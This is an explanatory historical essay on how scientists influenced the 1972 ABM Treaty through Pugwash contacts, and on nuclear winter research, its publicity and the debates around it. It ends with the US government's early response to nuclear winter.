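The argument makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that both sides want their weapons mainly for retaliation. In the early 1960s, the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming, and a general with such a plan might see a defence that rewards striking first as useful. The second is that governments react to each other's weapons fairly predictably. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) disputes this "action-reaction" account of the arms race and thinks it survives largely because few people know the history. But the history gives the account some support. According to von Hippel, the United States responded to the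 64 interceptors the Soviet Union built around Moscow by developing missiles with multiple warheads, which added thousands of warheads to the American arsenal.

### Udaipur and Dubna, 1964

Gell-Mann and Ruina, who had recently headed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took the argument to the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Carl Kaysen, until recently a deputy to McGeorge Bundy at the White House, was with them. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that they showed their paper to the Soviet delegates before anyone else, out of courtesy, and met the delegates for breakfast the next morning.

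Nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Then Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the head of the delegation, said that according to Niels Bohr a theory in physics now had to be crazy to be correct, and he called the Americans' paper "completely crazy". He said that people in Moscow recognised him and asked what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he added that the Soviet government would not get a single vote at the next election if it decided not to defend them.

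A few months later Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, a research town north of Moscow. Millionshchikov, who had no particular role there, sat down at his table in the cafeteria and asked whether he remembered the paper. "Well, it's not so crazy," Millionshchikov said, and went back to Moscow. Gell-Mann concluded, in his interview with Web of Stories, that somebody had persuaded Millionshchikov, who had come to Dubna only to tell him this.

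Gell-Mann told these stories in 1997, and his memory for dates was imperfect. But Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main study of the subject, also finds that Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. In between, he had met American scientists informally, away from the large conferences. This is unusually good evidence, since little survives of what any Soviet scientist thought about missile defence. It suggests that others changed their minds too. Evangelista and colleagues note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept keeping nuclear weapons for mutual deterrence, and that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them.

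"Not so crazy" falls short of agreement. If Millionshchikov did travel to Dubna to deliver a message, he may have been passing on officials' interest as well as his own opinion. The Soviet government had also heard about limits on defences from Washington, which had officially proposed a verified freeze on offensive and defensive strategic missiles in the same month as the Udaipur conference. The Soviet response was "lukewarm", according to the Pugwash Newsletter (1964).

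Soviet policy did not visibly change. That November the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an ABM, which Western analysts called Galosh, and it went on building the defences around Moscow.

### Two meetings in 1967

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for limiting ABMs. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was not. Millionshchikov had made much the same objection over breakfast at Udaipur more than three years earlier.

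Gell-Mann gives a more favourable account in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*. He recalls that the idea had caught hold "a little bit" in both governments before Glassboro, and that only the Vietnam War and then the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed an agreement. Kosygin's reply makes it hard to believe that the idea had caught hold among Soviet leaders by mid-1967. Nor did they depend on their scientists to hear the argument, since the American defence secretary had just made it to Kosygin in person.

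Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" defence called Sentinel, officially to stop a small Chinese attack.

That December seven Americans went to Moscow for three days of talks with Millionshchikov and his colleagues, as part of the bilateral study group that had grown out of the Pugwash conferences. Paul Doty led the American side, which included Ruina, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record of the talks, is one of the few documents from the time that show what the scientists said to each other.

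The Soviet side drew up the agenda, which included "ways of reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin". Four years earlier Millionshchikov had ridiculed the idea of leaving Moscow undefended. But the Americans had already sent their own agenda, in which they asked whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on ABMs, so the Soviet item was partly a response to an American request.

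Doty explained that stability required each side to have a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Ruina said that Soviet work on ABMs had made it harder for American opponents of missile defence to win the argument at home. He and another American, George Rathjens, said that it had also encouraged the United States to develop multiple warheads, though Rathjens conceded that this might be an overreaction. Aleksandr Shchukin, an expert on radio engineering who later joined the official Soviet delegation to the arms talks, asked whether the Americans were claiming that ABMs had triggered multiple warheads. He said that if they were, he disagreed, so at least one important Soviet scientist still rejected a central example of the arms race argument.

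Wiesner explained how the effect of a defence depended on the size of the arsenals. He had once thought that each side would need only 100 or 200 rockets to deter the other. If the two countries cut their forces that far, an ABM system would be extremely unsettling, because it could stop many of the remaining rockets. If they abolished the weapons, a defence might be a good thing, because it could stop a few built in secret.

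The Soviet participants thought it was the Americans who had changed their position. The historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he considered very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. He said that Soviet proposals had always aimed to reduce both at once. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to work out what ABMs would do. Millionshchikov also called the American change a definite advance. The Soviets had some motive to present their policy as consistent, but Wiesner largely agreed with them. The scientists seem to have influenced each other, although the usual account is that the Americans taught the Russians.

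Doty opened the meeting by regretting that the two sides had not kept in close contact for the past three years. So either most of the intensive persuasion took place in 1964, or Soviet scientists developed their views between 1964 and 1967 with little American help. Evangelista himself finds that some Soviet opponents of ABMs never went to Pugwash and formed their opinions by reading American publications and thinking about the technology.

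Vietnam also took up much of the meeting. Petr Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while it continued. Although the scientists could agree about missiles, only their governments could end the war or negotiate despite it.

### Access to Soviet leaders

The scientists could have changed Soviet policy only if someone took their views to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the few officials who decided on arms control. They certainly had the means to reach these men. Millionshchikov and the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich held high positions in Soviet science. The political leadership respected Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, who was due to give the visiting Americans lunch. Keldysh argued for concentrating on deterrence at an important meeting about Soviet offensive forces.

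Officials also followed the discussions directly. Evangelista reports that government officials attended the December 1967 meeting, where several men sat at the back of the room and said nothing. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist had argued for limits on ABMs while a military man in the same delegation opposed them. According to Evangelista, the disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders, and a KGB officer in the Soviet group could have reported directly to the top leadership.

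But almost no record shows a scientist advising a Soviet leader to give up missile defences. The lack of records is weaker evidence against the claim than it would be for the US government, because the Soviet government kept such advice secret and many of the files remain closed. Even so, historians have to infer the most important step from the opportunities scientists had to give this advice and from what the government did later.

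The 1972 report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy does not fill the gap. Evangelista quotes its statement that Pugwash participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that handled these problems. The report also attributes the ABM Treaty to Pugwash proposals, but it does the same for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty on the seabed, and each claim is less convincing as part of such a long list.

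### The talks and the treaty

In mid-1968 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate on both offensive and defensive missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the start, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Time's *Arms Control* described rival groups in Washington trying to influence the delegation beforehand. Advocates of disarmament wanted a moratorium on testing multiple warheads, and the Pentagon was anxious that nobody underestimate the Soviet military challenge.

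Soviet negotiators were keen to limit ABMs, and at one stage they wanted to settle that question before offensive weapons. They explained their position, in public and in private, in terms of strategic stability. This was a clear change in negotiating position, the third level of official response, and almost the opposite of what Kosygin had said at Glassboro.

The American position had changed too, and more publicly. Von Hippel writes that the Army planned to put Sentinel's interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads of up to five megatons, in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and Congress began to listen to the scientists who had criticised the system all along. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, estimated that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such matters opposed it. In 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard,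 which was meant mainly to protect missile silos. Von Hippel thinks that Congress's growing opposition forced Nixon to trade the system away while the Soviet Union would still give something for it.

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile base in North Dakota, but shut those defences down within months of completing them. Each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check that the other was complying, which avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests.

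A separate agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Wiesner had pointed out in Moscow in 1967 that if launchers were counted, which he thought was the only practical method, a missile with several warheads would count the same as a missile with one. Both countries took advantage of this, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. The ABM Treaty was a binding agreement, the fourth level of response, and it restricted the forces each side could build. Its effect at the fifth level was small, because neither government was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack by the other. It probably did more good by improving relations and making later negotiations easier.

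### Did the scientists make the difference?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists' advice best explains why Soviet leaders agreed to limit ABMs. The scientists had learned the stability argument from Americans they trusted, and they had access to the people who made the decision. The leaders came to use the argument in the same years that the scientists were promoting it. Evangelista considers none of the other reasons for limiting ABMs decisive, because many people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology and the leaders would not have given it up lightly.

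Trust was important. A Soviet reader of American journals would find the case for limits made in terms of American interests, and a Soviet diplomat who heard it from McNamara could suspect a trick. Wiesner and Doty could explain to people they had known for years why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, and answer their objections. In 1957 Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear strategy with Americans. Without these conversations, Millionshchikov and some of his colleagues would probably have changed their minds later or not at all.

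The case that scientists influenced the Soviet leaders is weaker. Soviet negotiators may have talked about stability because their American counterparts did, and because it was a good way to show that they were serious. American officials had been making the stability argument to the Soviets since 1964 and continued during the talks. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control agreement of some kind.

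How much the scientists' warnings mattered depends on whether Soviet leaders still believed in their own missile defences. Several Soviet ABM projects had failed, and according to some internal assessments the technology would not work. If the leaders accepted this, they were giving up very little. They may even have thought the treaty favoured them, since it also restricted the Americans, whose technology was better. They could then have signed it without being convinced that a successful defence was dangerous. If they still expected their defences to work, the warnings become much more important, because a government needs a strong reason to give up a weapon it believes in. The surviving evidence does not show which was the case.

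Both governments had so many other reasons for a treaty that they would probably have signed one of some kind even if the scientists had never met. But the scientists plausibly had a large influence on the Soviet negotiating position, since the Soviet eagerness to put strict limits on ABMs is harder to explain without them.

People study this episode because it looks like a success, so even if Evangelista is entirely right, it cannot show how often Track II diplomacy succeeds. That would require a comparison with the many unofficial dialogues that have been forgotten. The episode can show how such talks might work when the participants are close to power and their leaders are already inclined to agree.

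### Other evidence on Pugwash's influence

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives Pugwash less credit. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he attributes the treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how the world works and what policy should achieve. Its members included science advisers such as Wiesner and strategists such as Thomas Schelling. They developed the theory of arms control in the United States, and the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiating with Moscow. Meetings with Soviet scientists helped to spread the ideas, but Adler considers the community's success in Washington decisive.

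Adler's account fits the way American officials took up the argument, and explains why Soviet leaders heard the argument from so many sources. He also lists other Soviet motives for signing the treaty, including fear of the American lead in technology and a wish to be formally recognised as the United States' equal. The more these motives mattered, the weaker the treaty is as evidence that anyone in Moscow had accepted the theory.

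Some political scientists, including Brendan Green and Austin Long, argue that even in Washington many policymakers never accepted mutual vulnerability and kept looking for ways to gain a nuclear advantage. The treaty is compatible with this view, because a country that is rapidly adding accurate warheads to its missiles benefits if its rival cannot shoot them down. If Green and Long are right, Nixon could have signed for reasons that had little to do with stability, and it is misleading to describe the treaty as the moment when both governments adopted the scientists' way of thinking.

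Paul Rubinson reviewed the historical literature on Pugwash for the Urban Institute, an American think tank. Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation paid for the review, summarised it in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019). He thought it made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics, particularly through the test ban and the ABM Treaty. It cites people closely involved in both negotiations who credited the conferences directly. Karnofsky was also struck by how little this had cost, since the American group's income was only $21,000 in 1964. But he had not seen a highly detailed case for Pugwash's impact. A literature review also cannot provide much independent support for Evangelista's thesis, because his book is one of the main works any such review must rely on.

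Chen tried a statistical approach in *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*. He collected records of Pugwash attendance by about 5,000 scientists, along with international nuclear treaties, and divided the years from 1957 to 2007 into five periods. He then built a network with two layers. One layer links countries that cooperated on nuclear matters, for instance by joining the same treaty. The other links scientists who attended Pugwash meetings together. Each scientist is also linked to their own country.

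Chen tested whether countries whose scientists met at Pugwash were also more likely to cooperate. He used a network model that accounted for other factors, including trade, region, possession of nuclear weapons and each country's general attitude to treaties. He found the link in four of the five periods. In two of those periods, covering 1985 to 1999, countries with open political systems accounted for the result.

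Chen interprets this as scientists and governments reinforcing each other. Scientists gather information that helps governments cooperate, and governments limit what the scientists may do. The study is useful because it does not start from a famous success, but it cannot show whether the scientists' meetings or the governments' cooperation came first, since two governments on good terms may both sign treaties and let their scientists travel. The study places the ABM Treaty in a period from 1965 to 1984, so many of the meetings in the data took place after the treaty. The finding about open systems gives no particular support to Evangelista, whose argument depends on scientists in a closed system having unusually good access to its leaders.

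People who know Pugwash well still judge its influence differently. British Pugwash says its work helped the ABM negotiations, whereas Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about the organisation, write of its "modest impact on world politics".

### The end of the treaty

The treaty lasted thirty years. Either country could leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

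The United States and Russia agreed to further reductions in 2002 and 2010, so the withdrawal did not immediately set off the arms race that the scientists' argument might suggest. But the United States has put only a few dozen long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so Russia had little need to build hundreds of extra warheads to overwhelm them. Russia's leaders still worried about what might follow. When Vladimir Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons in 2018, he called them a response to the American withdrawal and said they could get past any missile defence.

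## The nuclear winter studies and how they were made public

In 1955 Russell warned that radioactive dust might end the human race. For nearly thirty years, fallout remained the best-known way a nuclear war could kill people in countries that took no part in it. In 1982 and 1983 a few atmospheric scientists drew attention to smoke instead. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block most of the sunlight over much of the northern hemisphere for weeks, and that land far from any target might freeze. They called this nuclear winter. Unlike Russell, they gave figures for the size of the war, the amount of smoke and the fall in temperature, so others could check their work.

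The atmospheric tests of the 1950s and early 1960s had caused no obvious change in the climate. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Sagan explained that the tests were spread over many years and took place in deserts, on coral atolls and on tundra, where they set no large fires.

### How smoke could cool the climate

Scientists begin a nuclear winter calculation by assuming how many warheads explode in a hypothetical war, how powerful they are and where they land. The most important feature of the war is the number that explode over cities and industrial centres, according to SCOPE's *Executive Summary*, which condenses a mid-1980s assessment by an international scientific committee. Even an attack on military targets would probably burn cities, because many bases and command centres are in or near them.

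A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite material kilometres away. The blast that follows starts more fires by wrecking buildings, though it can also blow out flames or bury fuel under rubble. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in one central column and draws in wind from every side. A conventional bombing raid caused a firestorm in Hamburg in 1943. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) report in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* that this fire covered only 12 square kilometres, but its smoke rose 9 to 12 kilometres. They thought a single modern warhead could ignite several hundred square kilometres at once.

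Soot, the black part of the smoke, does most of the damage to the climate because it absorbs sunlight so well. SCOPE estimated that soot makes up about a tenth of the smoke from forest fires, a quarter to a third of the smoke from burning wood and paper in cities, and half or more of the smoke from oil and plastics. Burning cities are therefore much more dangerous to the climate than burning forests.

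How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up over Europe and North America, has almost no rain, and soot can stay there for years. Pittock and colleagues describe a computer simulation of a fire covering 50 square kilometres of Denver on a thundery June day. With an intense fire, the air rose at more than 75 metres per second and carried over half the smoke into the stratosphere within half an hour. When the simulated fire gave off a tenth as much heat, much more of the smoke stayed near the ground. The simulation left out one of the main ways rain might have removed the smoke. Smoke lower down can also climb by itself, because the soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises.

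Winds then spread the smoke around the hemisphere in a week or two, and some of it crosses the equator. The ground cools because soot blocks incoming sunlight but lets most of the ground's infrared radiation escape. Thick rain clouds also block sunlight, but they send much of the infrared radiation back to the ground. Land cools within days, and the oceans cool much more slowly. Rainfall also declines because less water evaporates from a colder surface.

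### Estimating the loss of sunlight

A short calculation shows why the early results were alarming. The northern hemisphere covers about 255 million square kilometres, so 150 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over it would put about 0.6 grams above every square metre.

The amount of light this would absorb depends on the absorption coefficient, which is in effect the total area of shadow cast by one gram of smoke. With a coefficient of 2 square metres per gram, 0.6 grams would cast 1.2 square metres of shadow over each square metre of ground. Some light would still get through because many of the shadows overlap. The fraction that gets through is e^(−*am*), where *a* is the coefficient and *m* is the mass of smoke above each square metre. Here it is e^(−1.2), or about 30 per cent.

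Scientists have used different coefficients. A US National Academy of Sciences committee chose 2.0 for its main case in *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of its 1984 assessment. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) also uses 2.0 for a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust, but mentions 6.21 for pure smoke from cities. A coefficient of 4 is roughly midway between these. The table shows how much sunlight would reach the ground with each coefficient, both if the smoke covered the whole hemisphere and if it stayed between 30 and 70 degrees north, where most of the targets were.

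| Absorption (square metres per gram) | Whole hemisphere | 30 to 70 degrees north |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | about 30% | about 7% |
| 4 | about 10% | about 0.5% |
| 6.21 | about 3% | less than 0.1% |

These figures assume that the sun is directly overhead. When it is lower, its light takes a longer path through the smoke and less of it reaches the ground. The calculation also leaves out the light that smoke reflects back into space. Other omissions make it overstate the darkness, because rain would remove some of the smoke, the particles would clump together and absorb less light, and light would come through gaps in the cloud. The calculation doesn't estimate how long the darkness would last or how cold it would get.

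It does help explain a pattern the 1984 committee found in its more detailed work. When smoke already blocks nearly all the light, adding more makes little difference. The committee's main case involved 180 million tonnes of smoke, and the amount had to fall to about 40 or 50 million before the sky brightened much. Below that, the effects on light and temperature shrank quickly.

### The studies of the 1980s

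The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first study of the smoke in 1982, in a special issue on nuclear war of *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. They estimated that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil fields would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 per cent (quoted on AZ Quotes). They did not calculate the effect on temperatures. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review of the research and the policy debate, reports their conclusion that famine and disease would afflict all but a few of the survivors (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024).

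Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the temperatures in a study that became known as TTAPS, after their initials. Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and some of the group had worked on the atmosphere of Mars. They had also calculated how much the dust from large volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth. Sagan (1983) told readers of *Parade* magazine that their answers, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

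TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air divided into layers. Such a model needs little computing power, so they could simulate several dozen different wars. But it has no winds and, in this case, no ocean, so its results apply best to the middle of a continent. The baseline war used 5,000 megatons and produced 225 million tonnes of smoke. About a month later, the temperature on land had fallen to around −20°C, and it stayed below normal for some 300 days. In many of the other large wars, average light levels dropped to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983, *Nuclear winter*). TTAPS called their results "necessarily imprecise".

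In August 1983 Michael MacCracken of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which had no reason to favour disarmament, completed a study that broadly agreed with TTAPS. In one calculation, he simulated winter winds carrying 207 million tonnes of soot for three days. By then, smoke and dust thick enough to block nearly all the sunlight covered roughly 40 million square kilometres. The winds in this run did not respond to the heat the smoke absorbed, but a later version in which they did gave much the same result.

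The National Academy's 1984 committee assumed a larger war, in which the two sides exploded half of the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons, totaling 6,500 megatons (National Academies). In this scenario, about a thousand cities or parts of cities burned, and average daylight between 30 and 70 degrees north stayed below that of a very cloudy day for about two weeks. The committee warned that nobody could yet make detailed predictions, because no model could simulate winds, rain and sun-heated smoke together. But it considered a nuclear winter a clear possibility.

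Three-dimensional models, which divide the whole atmosphere into boxes and calculate the winds between them, soon replaced the single-column model. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, assumed a thick layer of smoke that lasted one to three weeks. In their model, temperatures in the interiors of continents could fall well below freezing within days, at any time of year. Soviet scientists had already found severe cooling with a cruder three-dimensional model.

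In 1986 two of these three Americans, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, published milder results and suggested that "nuclear autumn" might be a better name. Their newer model allowed for warm air from the oceans and for rain that removed some of the smoke. Robock and colleagues complain that the phrase led people in policy circles to believe that later work had disproved nuclear winter, although Thompson and Schneider had made clear that the effects would still be large. The complaint is fair, because SCOPE also expected average summer temperatures to fall only to those of autumn or early winter, and few crops would ripen if July became as cold as November.

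In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) argued that the new models had strengthened the theory. In like-for-like comparisons, he found temperature drops very similar to those in TTAPS. He also discussed evidence against his earlier estimates from a 1985 study, which found that attacks on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than TTAPS and others had assumed. SCOPE's scientists later raised that study's fuel estimate about tenfold, and Turco replied that the smoke from cities mattered more. Turco was defending his own paper, so his verdict on the temperatures calls for some caution, but SCOPE reached a similar conclusion about the danger after trying to avoid worst-case assumptions.

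### Regional wars and the argument about firestorms

After the Cold War, most scientists who had studied nuclear winter moved on to other subjects. Improved models in the early 1990s still predicted that a large war would cool the land by 10 to 20°C, but Scouras and colleagues found no major study published between 1994 and 2006.

The research revived in 2007, when *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) modelled a much smaller war, in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploded in South Asia and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the average global temperature fell by 1.25°C for several years, and rainfall declined by about a tenth. This was far from a nuclear winter, but the bombs had only 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals.

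In their other study that year, Robock and colleagues returned to war between the United States and Russia, assuming it produced 150 million tonnes of smoke. Their model included a full ocean and an atmosphere 80 kilometres deep. Several older models had stopped at 30 kilometres or lower, too low to show how far the smoke might rise. In the new model, sunlight lifted the soot into the upper stratosphere, and the amount took 4.6 years to fall to about a third. The world was 7 to 8°C colder for years and still 4°C colder after a decade, compared with about 5°C colder in the last ice age. Nights in Iowa stayed below freezing for more than a year, and in Ukraine for more than two. Global rainfall fell by 45 per cent.

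These results are good evidence about what a given amount of soot would do once it was high in the atmosphere, but poor evidence that a war would put that much there, because Robock and colleagues did not model the fires. They took their smoke estimates from earlier work so that they could compare the results.

The present disagreement is mainly about the fires. In 2014 a group led by Michael Mills calculated that the India–Pakistan war would cool the world by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C at its worst. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other large American weapons design laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model but added a detailed simulation of a burning city. Little of the smoke rose high enough to last, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter.

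Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen answered in 2019 that the Los Alamos fire was not typical of a dense Indian or Pakistani city, because it had too little to burn and did not become a firestorm. A team at Livermore ran its own simulation in 2020 and, according to Scouras and colleagues, found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than Mills had. The two laboratories probably disagreed because nobody knows how much fuel there is in a modern city or how much of it would burn after a nuclear explosion. Their institutional interests do not explain the disagreement, since both design nuclear weapons.

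In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress ordered a review of the science, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee had access to classified information on the modelling of smoke but did no modelling of its own. It proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has, and some had assumed that each side would fire all its warheads. The committee thought each side was more likely to fire about half.

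The review found some of the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and economies would respond. An error at one step also carries over to all the later ones. The committee therefore recommended that several groups run their models on the same assumptions and compare the results, as climate scientists do when studying global warming. Its members also advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The review didn't settle the argument. An article by Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, is subtitled "Scientists Are Divided".

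In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the physical and social effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027 (UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel has 21 members, and the last UN study of this breadth dates from 1988 (the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel met in Geneva in September 2026 (UNODA's *Session Program* (2026)).

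Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), an account of a meeting in June, describes modelling in which the largest amounts of soot cool the world by more than the last ice age did and damage fisheries that might otherwise have made up for lost harvests. Participants also discussed how a war could break the supply chains that many countries depend on for food. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for the UN panel, treats abrupt global cooling as well established. It puts the coldest period two to three years after the war and notes the dissent from Los Alamos.

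There is strong evidence that tens of millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cause a disastrous fall in temperature, but much weaker evidence on whether a particular war would put that much there. A war with thousands of warheads exploding over cities very plausibly could. Whether a war between India and Pakistan could depends on the unsettled question of firestorms.

### From *Parade* to *Science*

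The TTAPS scientists presented their results to almost 100 colleagues at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The public first heard about the results on 30 October, when *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, published Sagan's article. Sagan's television series *Cosmos* had made him probably the best-known scientist in the country. On 31 October, he and other scientists announced the findings at a two-day conference in Washington.

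American troops had invaded Grenada less than a week before the conference. Porter, who had worked on the publicity, thought the invasion had helped the conference get into the news. The government restricted coverage of the fighting, so reporters were short of material and "had to come back and write about something else", as quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985).

On 20 November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. ABC followed it with a live discussion among Sagan, Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and others. Sagan told viewers that a real war would be even worse than the film, and described nuclear winter. His audience was probably one of the largest any scientist had ever had.

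*Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article. In a companion paper in the same issue on how nuclear war would affect plants, animals and people, 20 scientists, including Sagan, wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

Sagan addressed officials and strategists in his essay in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. He had shown drafts to an unusually wide range of people, including Hans Bethe, Joseph Rotblat, McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and even Teller. He thanked them for comments or discussions but made clear that they were not responsible for his conclusions. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals as fast as possible to a level that could not cause a climatic catastrophe.

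Sagan put that threshold at between 500 and 2,000 warheads for the whole world. The two countries then had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for each other's homelands, and close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all types. Even cutting to 2,000 would have meant giving up about 96 per cent of that total. He wanted to make the catastrophe impossible, whatever leaders or machines did, and called this "elementary planetary hygiene".

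Sagan put the threshold so low partly because even a small war could burn cities. The smallest war in TTAPS used only about 100 megatons, all of it against cities, and he wrote that wars much smaller than the baseline could trigger many of the same effects. The 1984 committee's work gives some support to the idea of a threshold, since the effects shrank quickly below about 40 million tonnes of smoke.

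But the threshold is an amount of smoke, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of warheads. SCOPE estimated that fewer than 100 of the largest urban areas held more than a quarter of the developed world's combustible material. A few hundred warheads exploded over those cities might produce more soot than 2,000 aimed at missile silos in sparsely populated areas. Cutting the arsenals might even make cities more likely targets, since a country with few weapons is unlikely to be able to destroy its enemy's missiles and may threaten the enemy's cities instead. The largest war that the National Academies proposed for study in 2025 involved 2,000 warheads, the top of Sagan's range, but the committee did not estimate its effect on the climate.

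### Objections to the campaign

Scientists usually publish a paper before they talk to the press, which gives other experts a chance to find mistakes first. The TTAPS paper had not been published by 31 October, so a reporter could not simply ask an independent physicist to check it. Many people first read about its tentative result, which came from a one-dimensional model, in a popular magazine, and later corrections were unlikely to get as much attention.

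Sagan had left himself open to this objection. He began his *Foreign Affairs* essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake, so his critics could reasonably ask why he had not waited two months to meet the ordinary standard.

Sagan's defenders had a fairly good answer, because the results had been checked more than the order of events suggests. Nearly 100 scientists had gone through the findings in April, and the paper was in press when Sagan wrote the essay. He also mentioned half a dozen calculations by others that supported it and a National Academy panel that had come to similar conclusions. But outsiders could not see this checking. The panel's report did not come out for another year, so in 1983 readers had to take Sagan's word for what it had concluded.

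The policy advice drew more lasting criticism. Scouras and colleagues write that opponents saw Sagan in particular as a campaigner against nuclear weapons who was using the climate to win people over. A letter to The Scientist similarly described Crutzen and Birks's earlier article as a popularised study "directed toward support of the antinuclear weapons movement". Other critics thought the war scenarios were worst cases, or that it was too early to base policy on such uncertain science.

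Accusing scientists of bias does not show that their calculation is wrong, and MacCracken's results are good evidence that the early work was more than propaganda. The critics had a stronger case against the threshold, which depended on how many cities burned and how much soot each produced. These were among the least certain parts of the calculation, yet Sagan based his case for the largest disarmament in history on the threshold.

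The science alone also didn't imply large cuts. Someone who fully accepted TTAPS could have proposed smaller weapons that explode underground and start fewer fires, or a treaty against targeting cities. Scientists suggested both during the 1980s. Officials could also accept the climate research and use it to support policies they already preferred.

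## How the United States government responded to nuclear winter

In March 1985 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, sent Congress a 17-page report on nuclear winter. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), he accepted that smoke from a nuclear war might cool much of the northern hemisphere, and concluded that the United States already had the right policies for dealing with it. Officials talked about nuclear winter and paid for research on it, which are the two lowest levels of response, but there is no good evidence that they did more.

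### Talk and research

Reagan said publicly that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. In a New York Times interview in February 1985, he recalled a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July, and asked what a nuclear war might do if one volcano could do that. His remarks were notable because he was modernising his nuclear forces, but they did not commit him to any action.

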